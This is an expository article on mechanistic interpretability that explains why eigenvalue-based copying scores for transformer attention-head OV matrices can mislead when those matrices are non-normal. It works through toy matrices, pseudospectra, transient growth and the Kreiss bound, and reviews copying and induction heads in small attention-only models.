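# When eigenvalues mislead about what attention circuits amplify

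## Attention heads as matrices, and two ways to measure them

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, uses attention heads to move information between positions in a text. Each head contains a matrix that determines what the head writes when it attends to a given position. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer trained networks, often summarise this matrix by its eigenvalues. They take positive eigenvalues as a sign that the head copies what it reads, and negative ones as a sign that the head suppresses it. The practice goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which also warns that it can fail.

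Eigenvalues can mislead here because these matrices are generally non-normal, which means roughly that their eigenvectors are not at right angles to one another. The numerical analysts Embree and Trefethen give a general warning that eigenvalue predictions for non-normal matrices often do not match observations. How much this matters for an attention head depends on what one wants to know about it.

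### From tokens to logits

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers use heavily, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, according to a configuration file on Hugging Face. An embedding matrix W_E turns each token into a vector whose length, 768, is the model's width. This vector is the initial state of the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds its output to. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes every position separately. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix W_U converts the residual stream into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. The softmax function (exponentiate, then divide by the total) turns the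 logits into probabilities for the next token.

Layers only add to the residual stream, so its content at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and everything that earlier layers wrote. Its individual coordinates have no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. A measure of a head should therefore give the same value after such a rotation, and both measures below do.

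### One head, two matrices

Write x_j for the residual stream at position j. A head computes its output in three steps:

1. It forms a value vector at every position, v_j = W_V x_j, which in GPT-2 small has 64 numbers.
2. For each destination position i it takes a weighted average of the value vectors, r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j.
3. It maps the average back to full width and adds W_O r_i to the residual stream at position i.

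The weights A_ij form the attention pattern. They are non-negative, each row sums to 1, and in a model like GPT-2 a position gives no weight to positions after it. Substituting the steps into one another gives

output_i = Σ_j A_ij (W_O W_V) x_j.

The pattern A mixes positions, while the product W_O W_V acts on each vector alone. That product is the head's OV matrix.

The attention pattern depends on the QK matrix, W_Qᵀ W_K. The head takes the dot product of a query W_Q x_i at the destination and a key W_K x_j at each possible source, divides by the square root of the head dimension (here 8) and applies the softmax across sources. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) also gives this standard formula. The dot product equals x_iᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x_j, so the queries and keys affect the pattern only through the QK matrix. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*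 (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) gives the usual interpretation that the QK matrix captures where information comes from and the OV matrix captures what information moves.

| Object | Shape | In GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding W_E | width × vocabulary | 768 × 50,257 |
| W_Q, W_K, W_V (each) | head dimension × width | 64 × 768 |
| W_O | width × head dimension | 768 × 64 |
| QK matrix, OV matrix (each) | width × width, rank at most 64 | 768 × 768 |
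| Unembedding W_U | vocabulary × width | 50,257 × 768 |
| Token-level OV circuit | vocabulary × vocabulary, rank at most 64 | 50,257 × 50,257 |

Elhage and colleagues justify studying the two matrices separately with a thought experiment in which the model is run twice, the second time with every attention pattern fixed as recorded in the first run. In a model without MLPs, and ignoring layer normalisation, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens. Attention is nonlinear only in how it computes the pattern, and once the pattern is given, the OV matrix exactly describes what the head does.

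Treating heads one at a time is also mathematically exact. Textbooks stack the results of all 12 heads and multiply by one large output matrix, but cutting that matrix into 12 blocks and adding the products gives the same answer. It is less certain that a single head is the natural unit of function. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a model's attention weights into learned components and finds none of the query or key components confined to a single head. This is weak evidence, as the paper acknowledges, because a component can have weight in several heads without computing anything across them.

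The OV matrix has 589,824 entries, but the 98,304 numbers in its two factors determine all of them. It maps a subspace of at least 704 of its 768 input dimensions to zero. The factors are not unique, because inserting any invertible 64 × 64 matrix and its inverse between W_O and W_V leaves the product unchanged. Feng and Li (2026), in *Scaled Idempotence in Transformer Attention*, therefore study the product. They also describe how this applies to newer models with grouped-query attention, where several heads share one value matrix but each head still has its own W_O and hence its own OV matrix.

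Multiplying the OV matrix by the embedding on one side and the unembedding on the other gives the token-level OV circuit, W_U W_O W_V W_E, a vocabulary-by-vocabulary matrix with about 2.5 billion entries. Each token's column gives the effect of attending to that token on every output logit, and the diagonal entry is the effect on the token's own logit. In a model with one attention layer and no MLPs, this matrix describes the head's whole effect per unit of attention. In a deeper model, the attended position holds more than a token embedding, and later layers process what the head writes, so the circuit covers only the direct path from token to logit.

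Layer normalisation complicates this somewhat. Before each read, the model subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its spread, and applies a learned scale and offset. Elhage and colleagues fold everything except the division into the neighbouring weights. The division scales the vector by a positive factor that varies with the input, so it can change the size of what a head writes but cannot flip its sign.

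### Eigenvalues and singular values

An eigenvector of a square matrix M is a non-zero vector v that M multiplies by a number λ, called the eigenvalue, so that Mv = λv. The matrix D with rows (2, 0) and (0, −1) doubles (1, 0) and reverses (0, 1), so its eigenvalues are 2 and −1. Eigenvalues can also be complex. The matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0) rotates every vector in the plane by 90 degrees, so it has no real eigenvectors, and its eigenvalues are i and −i.

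Singular values measure amplification without requiring the output to keep the input's direction. Any matrix M has a set of orthogonal unit inputs v₁, v₂, … that it sends to orthogonal outputs Mv_k = σ_k u_k, where u_k is a unit vector and σ_k is at least zero. The σ_k are the singular values, and the v_k and u_k are the right and left singular vectors. M turns the sphere of unit inputs into an ellipsoid, and the singular values are the lengths of its semi-axes. The largest, σ₁, is the greatest amplification M can give to any input. For D the singular values are 2 and 1, the absolute values of its eigenvalues.

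Adding one entry to D gives the matrix N, with rows (2, 3) and (0, −1). N still has the eigenvalues 2 and −1, with eigenvectors (1, 0) and (−1, 1). Its singular values are about 3.70 and 0.54. The input direction that N stretches most is roughly (0.53, 0.85), and the output lies about 72 degrees away from it.

The two measures also respond differently to reversing the order of a matrix product. For any two matrices whose products in both orders exist, AB and BA have the same non-zero eigenvalues. The non-zero eigenvalues of a GPT-2 small OV matrix can therefore be computed from the 64 × 64 matrix W_V W_O, and those of the token-level OV circuit from the 64 × 64 matrix W_V W_E W_U W_O. These two small matrices differ, so a head can have one set of eigenvalues in the residual stream and another at the level of tokens. Singular values can change when the order is reversed. Suppose a head reads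 the first coordinate of a two-dimensional stream and writes that coordinate times the vector (3, 4). Its OV matrix has rows (3, 0) and (4, 0), with non-zero eigenvalue 3 and largest singular value 5. The reversed product is the single number 3, so its eigenvalue and singular value are both 3.

Elhage and colleagues' software mistakenly applied the order-reversing shortcut to the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, or equivalently of its squared singular values. In a published correction, they suggest that the programmer may have carried the eigenvalue rule over to singular values. The error affected one diagram, which understated the interaction between heads.

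### Normal matrices and the departure from normality

A matrix is normal if it has a full set of orthogonal eigenvectors or, equivalently, if it commutes with its conjugate transpose. D is normal, as is every symmetric matrix and every rotation. N is not, because its eigenvectors meet at 45 degrees. The singular values of a normal matrix are the absolute values of its eigenvalues. For any other matrix the two differ, within limits given by three standard facts.

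The largest eigenvalue size never exceeds the largest singular value, σ₁, because σ₁ is the maximum stretch over all inputs, including eigenvectors. *What Is a (Non)normal Matrix?* (2020) gives an upper bound on σ₁, equal to the largest eigenvalue size times the condition number of the eigenvector matrix. This condition number equals 1 when the eigenvectors are orthogonal and grows without limit as they approach the same direction. For N, the condition number is about 2.41, so the upper bound is 4.83, while the actual value of σ₁ is 3.70.

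The squared magnitudes of a matrix's eigenvalues sum to at most its squared Frobenius norm, with equality only for normal matrices. The proof uses the Schur decomposition, which rotates any square matrix into upper triangular form with its eigenvalues on the diagonal. Rotation doesn't change the Frobenius norm, so the squared norm equals the sum of the squared magnitudes of the eigenvalues and of the entries above the diagonal. N is already triangular, and its squared norm of 14 is 4 + 1 from the eigenvalues plus 9 from above the diagonal.

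Third, the eigenvalues sum to the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. In a token-level OV circuit, the trace adds up every token's effect on its own logit, so the eigenvalue copying score, which ranges from −1 to 1, has this sum in its numerator. A matrix with a positive trace can still reverse part of its input, as D and N both do with a trace of 1.

The part of the norm above the diagonal measures non-normality. The numerical analyst Peter Henrici defined the departure from normality as the square root of ‖M‖_F² − Σ|λ_k|², where ‖M‖_F is the Frobenius norm. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, divide it by ‖M‖_F, so that it runs from 0 for a normal matrix to 1 for a matrix whose eigenvalues are all zero. From here on, "departure from normality" means this ratio. For N it is 3/√14, or about 0.80. Its square is the share of the squared norm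 that the eigenvalues do not account for, which is about 64 percent for N.

An OV matrix tends to score high on this measure for reasons unrelated to training. It reads from one 64-dimensional subspace and writes to another, and two random subspaces of that size in 768 dimensions barely overlap: the squared cosines of the angles between them average 64/768, or 1/12. If W_O and W_V have independent Gaussian entries, the squared magnitudes of their product's eigenvalues sum to only about 4 percent of its squared Frobenius norm, which gives a departure of about 0.98. We therefore need to compare a trained head's departure with that of a suitable random matrix before treating a high value as a finding.

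### Direction, size and composition

To say that a head "amplifies" something can mean at least three things, and the eigenvalue reading tends to run them together.

**Does the head write back the direction it read?** The dot product of x with Mx measures this for a unit input x and OV matrix M. If it is positive, the head adds to x at the destination; if it is negative, the head writes against x. For a real eigenvector, the dot product equals the eigenvalue, so the usual reading is correct. Its average over all directions is the trace divided by the width, so the eigenvalues also determine the average. They constrain the dot product much less for an input that is not an eigenvector. If a symmetric matrix has eigenvalues 2 and −1, the dot product always lies between −1 and 2, but for the non-symmetric matrix N, which has the same eigenvalues, it ranges from about −1.62 to 2.62. Complex eigenvalues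 need separate care because a 90-degree rotation has eigenvalues of size 1, yet its dot product is zero for every input.

**Singular values govern the size of what the head writes**, which is the length of Mx. Given the input (0, 1), N returns (3, −1), a vector of length 3.16. Only the −1 lies along the input, and the larger component, 3, is perpendicular to it. A later layer may well respond to that component, but its size can't be determined from the eigenvalue −1. Singular values, however, carry no sign. The identity matrix, which copies everything, has the same singular values as its negative, which would erase everything at a position that attends to itself. Fernando and Guitchounts make a related complaint about earlier studies of transformers, that singular values discard the rotation visible in complex eigenvalues.

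Attention heads compose when a later head uses an earlier head's output. Their combined effect includes the product of their OV matrices and, across positions, the product of their attention patterns. Eigenvalues are a reliable guide here in one case, when the same matrix is applied repeatedly. Its powers shrink to zero exactly when every eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in absolute value. But this describes the limit, and a network has a finite number of layers. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) makes this point about attention patterns, where the first few multiplications may produce transient growth, a temporary increase that the eigenvalues do not predict.

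When the matrices differ, their eigenvalues don't determine the eigenvalues of their product. *What Is the Spectral Radius of a Matrix?* gives two examples. In the first, A has rows (0, 1) and (0, 1), and B has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). Each has eigenvalues 0 and 1, but AB has an eigenvalue of 2. In the second, A keeps only the first coordinate and B only the second. Each again has eigenvalues 0 and 1, but the product is zero. Singular values are slightly more informative, since the largest singular value of a product is at most the product of the largest singular values. The first pair reaches that bound (√2 times √2), while for the second pair the bound is 1 and the actual value is 0. Whether two heads reinforce or cancel each other depends on how the directions that one writes line up with the directions that the other reads, and one has to multiply the matrices to find out.

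## Small matrices whose eigenvalues misstate what they do

Three 2 × 2 matrices show how eigenvalues can be misleading about what a head does. Each is the OV matrix of a toy model with two tokens and a two-dimensional residual stream. Token 1 has the embedding (1, 0), token 2 has the embedding (0, 1), and the two coordinates are also the two logits. W_E and W_U are therefore identity matrices, so the OV matrix equals the token-level OV circuit, and each column gives what attending to the corresponding token adds to each logit.

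P has rows (5, −4) and (2, −1). From here on, N has rows (0, 10) and (0, 0), not (2, 3) and (0, −1) as before. B has rows (0.9, 10) and (0, 0.9).

| | P | N | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues | 3 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0.9 and 0.9 |
| Eigenvalue copying score | 1 | undefined (0/0) | 1 |
| Singular values | 6.77 and 0.44 | 10 and 0 | 10.08 and 0.08 |
| Departure from normality | 0.88 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Attending to token 2 adds, to token 1's logit | −4 | 10 | 10 |
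| Attending to token 2 adds, to its own logit | −1 | 0 | 0.9 |

### Positive eigenvalues, and a token that lowers its own logit

P sends (2, 1) to (6, 3) and leaves (1, 1) unchanged, so its eigenvalues are 3 and 1 and its copying score is the highest possible. But its second column is (−4, −1), so attending to token 2 lowers token 2's own logit by 1. The trace is still positive, at 4, because attending to token 1 raises token 1's own logit by 5.

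Two positive eigenvalues can produce a negative effect because neither token is an eigenvector. Token 2 is a combination of the two eigenvectors,

(0, 1) = 2 × (1, 1) − (2, 1).

P leaves the (1, 1) part alone and triples the (2, 1) part, which gives 2 × (1, 1) − 3 × (2, 1) = (−4, −1). The eigenvectors are only about 18 degrees apart, so token 2 is the sum of two longer vectors that mostly cancel. P triples only one of them, so they no longer cancel as they did. A symmetric matrix has orthogonal eigenvectors, which cannot cancel like this, so one with eigenvalues 3 and 1 would raise every token's own logit by at least 1. Elhage and colleagues' warning in their framework paper is about non-orthogonal eigenvectors like P's.

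The cancellation can be much greater than in P. *Pseudospectra and Nonnormal Dynamical Systems* (Embree and Carden, 2012) works through a differential equation whose matrix has rows (−1/2, 500) and (0, −5). Both eigenvalues are negative, so every solution eventually decays. But the starting point (1, 1) is about 112 times one unit eigenvector minus 111 times the other. The second part decays faster, so it cancels less and less of the first, and by time 0.4 the solution has grown to a length of about 77.

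A token's probability can rise even when its logit falls, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. If the toy model's two logits start out equal, attending to token 2 through P raises token 2's probability from 50 to 95 percent, because token 1's logit falls further. If the vocabulary also includes a third token with the same starting logit, which the head doesn't change, token 2's probability drops from 33 to 27 percent. So whether P suppresses token 2 depends on the other tokens in the vocabulary.

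Reversing the signs of P's two off-diagonal entries removes the ambiguity. The new matrix, with rows (5, 4) and (−2, −1), has the same eigenvalues and singular values as P. Attending to token 2 still lowers its own logit by 1 but now raises token 1's by 4, so in the two-token model token 2's probability falls from 50 percent to 0.7 percent. Eigenvalues and singular values therefore can't distinguish a head that makes token 2 almost certain from one that nearly rules it out, but the matrix's columns can.

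P's largest singular value, 6.77, is more than twice its larger eigenvalue. The input that attains it is roughly (0.79, −0.61), which the toy model can never produce because attention weights are non-negative and the head receives only weighted averages of (1, 0) and (0, 1). Among those averages, token 1 alone gives the longest output, with length 5.39. In a deeper model, the residual stream can point in directions that no average of embeddings can, so the full 6.77 may be attainable.

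### The symmetric part tests every direction

The diagonal of P shows what happens to the two tokens, but a residual stream can hold any mixture of directions. Whether a head always writes towards its input depends on the sign of xᵀMx, the dot product of x with Mx, for every input x.

Because xᵀMx is a single number, it equals its own transpose, xᵀMᵀx. It therefore also equals xᵀSx, where

S = (M + Mᵀ)/2

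is the symmetric part of M. Because S is symmetric, its smallest and largest eigenvalues are the exact limits of xᵀSx over all unit inputs. A head thus pushes every direction towards itself if and only if all eigenvalues of S are positive. This test is exact, which the same test on the eigenvalues of M is not.

The symmetric part of P has rows (5, −1) and (−1, −1). Its eigenvalues are 2 ± √10, or about 5.16 and −1.16, so P fails. The direction P opposes most is about (0.16, 0.99), close to token 2, and P writes against about 28 percent of all directions in the plane. N's symmetric part has eigenvalues 5 and −5, and B's has 5.9 and −4.1, so all three matrices fail, including the two with perfect copying scores.

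Numerical analysts call the set of all these dot products, including those from complex unit vectors, the numerical range. Embree and Carden note that it always contains the eigenvalues and that, for a normal matrix, it is the smallest convex region that does. So if S has only positive eigenvalues, the eigenvalues of M must all have positive real parts. The converse holds for normal matrices but can fail for others, as P shows.

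A trained head will nearly always fail the test over the full residual stream because it writes partly into directions it does not read. The head in the earlier example reads the first coordinate and writes that coordinate times (3, 4). Its only non-zero eigenvalue is 3, but its symmetric part has rows (3, 2) and (2, 0), with eigenvalues 4 and −1. An OV matrix of rank 64 in 768 dimensions can avoid negative eigenvalues in S only if it writes to exactly the subspace it reads from. Suppose S has no negative eigenvalues and the head does not read some direction x, so that Mx = 0. Then xᵀSx = 0, which forces Sx = 0 and hence Mᵀx = 0, so the head never writes along x either. For real heads, the yes-or-no answer is therefore less useful than the sizes of the negative eigenvalues and their eigenvectors, which one can compare with the inputs the head actually receives.

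### Zero eigenvalues and a tenfold gain

N has zeros on and below its diagonal, so both eigenvalues are zero. Attending to token 1 changes no logits. Attending to token 2 raises token 1's logit by 10, enough to take its probability from 50 percent to above 99.99 percent. A head that has learned to predict "Francisco" after "San" might contain a component like N.

N's two zero eigenvalues correctly indicate that it does no copying, but they don't imply that the head is inactive or weak. N amplifies token 2 by a factor of 10, and the eigenvalues don't reflect this because none of N's output leads back to token 2.

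A three-token example shows how much depends on that return path. Suppose attending to token 1 raises token 2's logit by 10, attending to token 2 raises token 3's by 10, and attending to token 3 raises token 1's by 10. This matrix is normal but not symmetric, as *Non-Normal Interactions Create Socio-Economic Bubbles* (Sornette, Lera and colleagues, 2022) notes for a directed cycle of three nodes. All three eigenvalues, two of them complex, have size 10, as do the singular values. If we delete the link from token 3 back to token 1, every eigenvalue drops to zero, but the largest singular value stays at 10 and the head treats tokens 1 and 2 exactly as before. The paper, which studies how traders influence one another, associates non-normality with networks that are both directed and hierarchical. A head that maps first words to second words, with few links back, would have much the same structure.

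### Eigenvalues that a small change can move

B has a copying score of 1, and each token raises its own logit by 0.9. But attending to token 2 also raises token 1's logit by 10, so if the two tokens start out equally likely, token 2's probability falls to about 0.01 percent. The score gives the right sign for each token's effect on its own logit but the wrong prediction for token 2's probability, because copying is a small part of what B does.

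B's eigenvalues are also sensitive to small changes in its entries. If its lower-left entry changes from 0 to 0.09, the eigenvalues λ satisfy (0.9 − λ)² = 10 × 0.09 = 0.9, so they are 0.9 ± √0.9, or about −0.05 and 1.85. One eigenvalue has changed sign and the other has roughly doubled, although the change has norm 0.09, less than 1 percent of B's norm of 10.08. If the entry is −0.09 instead, the eigenvalues are the complex pair 0.9 ± 0.95i. Either change moves the largest singular value by less than 0.001 and leaves each token's effect on its own logit unchanged. Sorting heads by the signs of their eigenvalues can therefore depend on an entry that hardly affects the output.

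Pseudospectra measure this fragility. Choose a small positive number ε. The ε-pseudospectrum of M is the set of complex numbers z that satisfy either of two equivalent conditions:

- **Perturbation:** z is an eigenvalue of M + E for some matrix E with norm less than ε.
- **Resolvent:** the matrix (zI − M)⁻¹, called the resolvent, has norm greater than 1/ε. At an eigenvalue the inverse does not exist, and by convention its norm is infinite.

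"Norm" here means the largest singular value. Embree and Carden prove the equivalence as follows. If E has norm below ε and z is an eigenvalue of M + E with unit eigenvector v, then (zI − M)v = Ev, which is shorter than ε. The resolvent maps Ev back to v, which has length 1, so its norm exceeds 1/ε. Conversely, if the resolvent's norm exceeds 1/ε, some unit vector v has a remainder r = Mv − zv shorter than ε. Setting E = −rv*, where v* is the conjugate transpose of v, gives (M + E)v = Mv − r = zv, so z is an eigenvalue of a matrix within ε of M.

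The step through v also shows that a pseudospectrum describes the original matrix, not only its neighbours. B sends the unit vector (0.996, 0.094) to (1.840, 0.085), which points within 3 degrees of the input and is about 1.84 times as long. B has no eigenvalue near 1.84, but 1.85, found by perturbing the corner entry, describes B's effect on this vector well. Trefethen (2018), in *Nonnormality and pseudospectra*, argues mainly that the eigenvalues of a strongly non-normal matrix "lose their significance" for its behavior, and treats sensitivity to perturbation as the lesser issue. He recommends routinely plotting pseudospectra alongside eigenvalues to check whether the eigenvalues are likely to be meaningful.

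For a normal matrix the check always comes out well. Its ε-pseudospectrum consists of discs of radius ε around the eigenvalues, so a change smaller than ε moves no eigenvalue by ε or more. For other matrices the discs are only the minimum. The Bauer–Fike theorem limits how much further the region can extend, provided M has a full set of eigenvectors. If V is a matrix with those eigenvectors as columns, then every eigenvalue of M + E lies within

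κ(V) × ‖E‖

of some eigenvalue of M, where κ(V) = ‖V‖ ‖V⁻¹‖ is the condition number. Caravelli (2025), in *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems*, derives it from a bound on the resolvent.

With unit eigenvectors, P's eigenvector matrix V has a condition number of about 6.16, so a change must have norm at least 1/6.16, or 0.16, to bring an eigenvalue of P down to zero. The true threshold is P's smallest singular value, 0.44, which is nearly three times the bound. The bound can be much looser. Replacing B's lower-right entry with 0.8 gives a matrix with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.8 and an eigenvector matrix with a condition number of about 200. For a change of norm 0.09, the theorem then allows the eigenvalues to move by up to 18, but adding 0.09 in the lower-left corner gives eigenvalues of 1.8 and −0.1, a movement of 0.9. The theorem does not apply to B itself, because B has a repeated eigenvalue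 and only one eigenvector direction, so no V exists. B's eigenvalues move in proportion to the square root of the entry added in the lower-left corner, which for small enough changes is much larger than any fixed multiple of that entry.

Larger matrices can be worse than B. Basak (2025), in *Spectral Properties of Random Perturbations of Non-Normal Toeplitz Matrices*, considers an n × n matrix with ones just above the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so all its eigenvalues are zero. Putting a number δ in the bottom-left corner spreads the eigenvalues evenly around a circle of radius δ^(1/n). At n = 64, the head dimension in GPT-2 small, a corner entry of one ten-millionth moves all 64 eigenvalues from zero to size 0.78. Rounding errors can do the same. When Basak applied a random rotation to the 1,000-dimensional version and computed its eigenvalues in Mathematica, most were near the unit circle.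 A trained head is unlikely to resemble this extreme matrix closely, but the example is a reason to perturb a head's weights slightly and recompute before interpreting the exact position of an eigenvalue, especially one near zero.

### Transient growth

So far each matrix has acted once. The powers of B must eventually shrink to zero, since both its eigenvalues are below 1, but first they grow. Multiplying B by itself k times gives a matrix with rows

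(0.9ᵏ, 10k × 0.9ᵏ⁻¹) and (0, 0.9ᵏ).

The upper-right entry contains a growing factor, k, and a shrinking one, 0.9ᵏ⁻¹. At first the growing factor wins.

| Power k | Largest singular value of Bᵏ | Eigenvalue of Bᵏ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 18.0 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 32.8 | 0.59 |
| 9 | 38.7 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 38.7 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 27.0 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 2.9 | 0.005 |

The norm climbs to about 39 at the ninth and tenth powers, whose upper-right entries are equal, and does not drop below 1 until the 63rd. This temporary increase is called transient growth. Each application keeps 90 percent of each coordinate and adds ten times the token 2 coordinate to the token 1 coordinate. If the input is one unit of token 2, the token 1 coordinate grows until the shrinking contribution from token 2 no longer exceeds the 10 percent loss.

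Non-normality alone does not produce such a climb. N departs from normality even more than B does, as measured by the ratio in the table, but N² is the zero matrix, so N can amplify a vector tenfold once before a second application reduces it to zero. Embree and Carden remark that single-number measures of this kind, including Henrici's, are not "of much use in practice". N and B support this, at least for matrix powers. P shows no transient growth either, because its eigenvalue of 3 makes its powers grow indefinitely.

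### The Kreiss constant

A pseudospectrum can reveal transient growth without anyone computing the powers. If the eigenvalues all lie inside the unit circle but a tiny change can push one well outside it, some power of the matrix must be large. The Kreiss constant makes this precise. Mitchell (2019), in *Computing the Kreiss Constant of a Matrix*, gives it in two equivalent forms, one for each definition of the pseudospectrum:

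K(M) = sup over |z| > 1 of (|z| − 1) × ‖(zI − M)⁻¹‖

K(M) = sup over ε > 0 of (ρ_ε(M) − 1)/ε

Here "sup" means the least upper bound, in effect the maximum, and ρ_ε(M) is the farthest from zero that an eigenvalue can get when M changes by at most ε. The second form compares how far an eigenvalue moves outside the unit circle with the size of the change in M. For a normal matrix with no eigenvalue outside the circle, K is 1.

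Changing only the corner entry of B gives almost exactly its constant. Setting this entry to δ moves one eigenvalue to 0.9 + √(10δ). The ratio (√(10δ) − 0.1)/δ is greatest at δ = 0.004, where the eigenvalue is 1.1 and the ratio is 0.1/0.004 = 25. Changing the other entries too adds only about 0.01.

The Kreiss matrix theorem bounds transient growth from both sides. For an n × n matrix,

K(M) ≤ sup over k ≥ 0 of ‖Mᵏ‖ ≤ e × n × K(M),

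where e is about 2.718. For B this reads 25 ≤ 39 ≤ 136. For N, whose constant is about 2.6, it reads 2.6 ≤ 10 ≤ 14.1. P's constant is infinite, as it must be when an eigenvalue lies outside the unit circle.

Heinz-Otto Kreiss proved the original theorem in 1962, with an astronomically large upper bound. According to Mitchell, it took at least nine steps over nearly thirty years to bring it down to e × n, which Spijker finally proved in 1991. At a width of 768 that factor is still about 2,090, so the upper bound leaves a great deal open. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Inertia-Sensitive Kreiss Bounds for J-Selfadjoint Matrices*, describe two reductions that apply to an OV matrix. The dimension n can give way to the degree of the minimal polynomial, the lowest-degree polynomial that sends the matrix to zero. A matrix of rank 64 has a minimal polynomial of degree at most 65, which cuts the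 factor to about 177. They also state a bound for each power separately,

‖Mᵏ‖ ≤ (k + 1)(1 + 1/k)ᵏ × K(M),

in which the dimension does not appear. At k = 12, the number of layers in GPT-2 small, the factor is about 34. At k = 1 it is 4, which for N gives 10.4 against a true norm of 10.

A matrix with a small Kreiss constant K can still have large powers. *Operators with small Kreiss constants* (Chalmoukis, Tsikalas and Yakubovich, 2025) shows that even for K fixed above 1 but arbitrarily close to it, the largest possible norm of a matrix power grows faster than any fixed power of the logarithm of the dimension. For one attention head, it is simpler to compute the norms of the powers directly. Since (W_O W_V)ᵏ equals W_O (W_V W_O)ᵏ⁻¹ W_V, each further power takes only one more 64 × 64 multiplication, and a dozen exact norms are more informative than a bound with a factor of 34 in it.

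### A head normally acts once

*Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability* (2026) states the same two-sided bound. But the theorem concerns powers of a single matrix, and a standard transformer gives no reason to take powers of an OV matrix. Each layer has its own weights, so during one pass through the model, a head's OV matrix acts once on what the head reads, and different matrices then process the result. The tenfold gain of B, which the largest singular value already gives, is relevant to such a head, but the climb to 39 is not. The theorem also does not cover products of different matrices, such as the products of attention patterns in which researchers have measured transient growth in trained models.

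Powers would matter in a model that ran the same layer in a loop. Even there, each layer adds its output to the residual stream. If a position attended only to itself, and we ignore the MLP and the normalisation, each pass would multiply the stream by I + M, whose eigenvalues are those of M plus 1. For B they are both 1.9, so the stream would grow without limit, whereas the powers of B rise and then decay. The powers of B itself would apply only if each pass fed the head its own previous output and nothing else.

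## Copying heads in small attention-only transformers

Researchers first used eigenvalues to identify copying in very small models, where this mostly worked. Elhage and colleagues trained transformers with one or two attention layers and no MLPs, typically with 12 heads of dimension 64 per layer. A head in a one-layer model relates three tokens at a time: the current token, the earlier token it attends to, and a possible next token whose logit the earlier token changes.

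When the QK and OV matrices were multiplied out at the level of tokens, many of the largest entries reflected copying. Attending to a token raised that token's own logit and, to a lesser extent, the logits of similar tokens. Some heads could also copy a word that was tokenised differently the second time. For example, "Ralph" is a single token after a space, but without the space it splits into "R" and "alph". When such a head reaches "R", it attends back to the earlier "Ralph" and raises the logit of "alph". This is copying in any useful sense, although the entry that links "Ralph" to "alph" is not on the diagonal of the token-level OV circuit.

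### From large entries to a single score

The token-level OV circuit has 2.5 billion entries, too many to read, so Elhage and colleagues looked for a summary statistic. Copying seemed a promising target because it maps a vector to itself, much as a matrix maps an eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue to a positive multiple of itself. If v is an eigenvector of the circuit with eigenvalue λ > 0, then v is a weighted combination of tokens, and the head turns it into the same combination of logits, multiplied by λ. Most eigenvectors have entries of both signs, such as positive weights on plural words and negative weights on singular ones. Attention weights can't be negative, but because the circuit is linear, the eigenvector still describes a difference between inputs. In this example, shifting attention from singular words to plural ones shifts the logits in the same direction.

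The eigenvalue copying score condenses the whole spectrum into one number:

score = Σλ_k / Σ|λ_k|.

Complex eigenvalues of a real matrix come in conjugate pairs, so their imaginary parts cancel in the score's numerator, but their full magnitudes add to the denominator. A head that mainly rotates its input therefore scores near 0. If all the eigenvalues are real, the score is the positive eigenvalues' share of the total magnitude minus the negative eigenvalues' share. Larger eigenvalues therefore have more weight. For example, the eigenvalues 9, −1, −1 and −1 give a score of 0.5, although three of the four are negative.

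In the one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads appeared to be "significantly copying", which agreed with what Elhage and colleagues saw when they inspected the entries. For comparison, they looked at randomly initialised weights, whose eigenvalues resembled those of a matrix with independent Gaussian entries (a Ginibre matrix), which are symmetric between positive and negative and often complex.

### Induction heads at the positive extreme

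The two-layer model was a harder test of the score. Some of its second-layer heads are induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head attends to B and raises B's logit. To find B, it relies on a first-layer head that attends to the previous token and writes information about it into the current position. B's position then contains information about A, which the induction head uses in its keys. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition.

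If the account is right, two matrices should have positive eigenvalues. One is the induction head's OV circuit, since the head copies B. The other is the part of its attention score that compares the current token with the recorded previous token,

W_Eᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) (W_O′ W_V′) W_E,

where the primes mark the first-layer head. Each diagonal entry is the score a token gets for matching itself. Elhage and colleagues plotted every head by the positivity of both sets of eigenvalues, and all the induction heads were in the extreme positive corner.

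They considered whether the result was circular, because they had first noticed these heads for their unusually large K-composition. But they had measured composition by the norm of a matrix product, which has no sign. A large product could as easily have had negative eigenvalues, so the selection did not favour positive OV circuits. This answers the concern about sign, but the plot covers only a handful of heads in one model.

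A later correction to the composition diagram showed that two of the induction heads also rely on another first-layer head, which attends to the last several tokens. The single matrix above therefore describes only part of how these two heads find B.

### The caveat, the alternatives and the choice

Elhage and colleagues describe positive eigenvalues as showing that a matrix is "copying on average", but they do not treat the score as proof of copying. They point out that eigenvectors need not be orthogonal, so a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower some tokens' own logits, as the matrix P does.

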